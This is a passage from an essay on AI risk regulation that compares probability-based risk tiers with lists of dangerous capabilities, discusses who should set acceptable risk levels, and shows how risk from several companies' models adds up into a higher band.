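How much the objection matters depends on what the standard fixes. A list of dangerous skills can go out of date when models become able to cause the same harm in another way. A 3 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people will mean the same in 2030 as it does now, even if every test behind the estimate has changed. Caputo's tiers should therefore go out of date more slowly than Pistillo's list, but they are easier to criticize for false precision, because testers can't observe a tiny probability the way they can observe a skill.

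Waiting for better science also has drawbacks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some companies treat a threshold as a signal to stop, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards, and that companies often leave out a safety margin. The EU's code of practice calls for tiers but lets each company write its own. In American aviation, the regulator, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should decide how much risk from AI is acceptable.

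A common scale would also help governments estimate the total risk. If ten companies each released a model with a risk of 3 in 100,000, the sum would be 30 in 100,000, which is in Band 3 although each model is in Band 2. Even this sum could be too low, because the baseline in the invented form leaves out attacks that would have succeeded with another company's model. An attack that any of the ten models would have made possible would therefore appear in none of the ten figures. To include such attacks, each company would have to publish a second estimate with an older baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses for its High rating in biology, and the regulator would have to avoid counting the same attack ten times.
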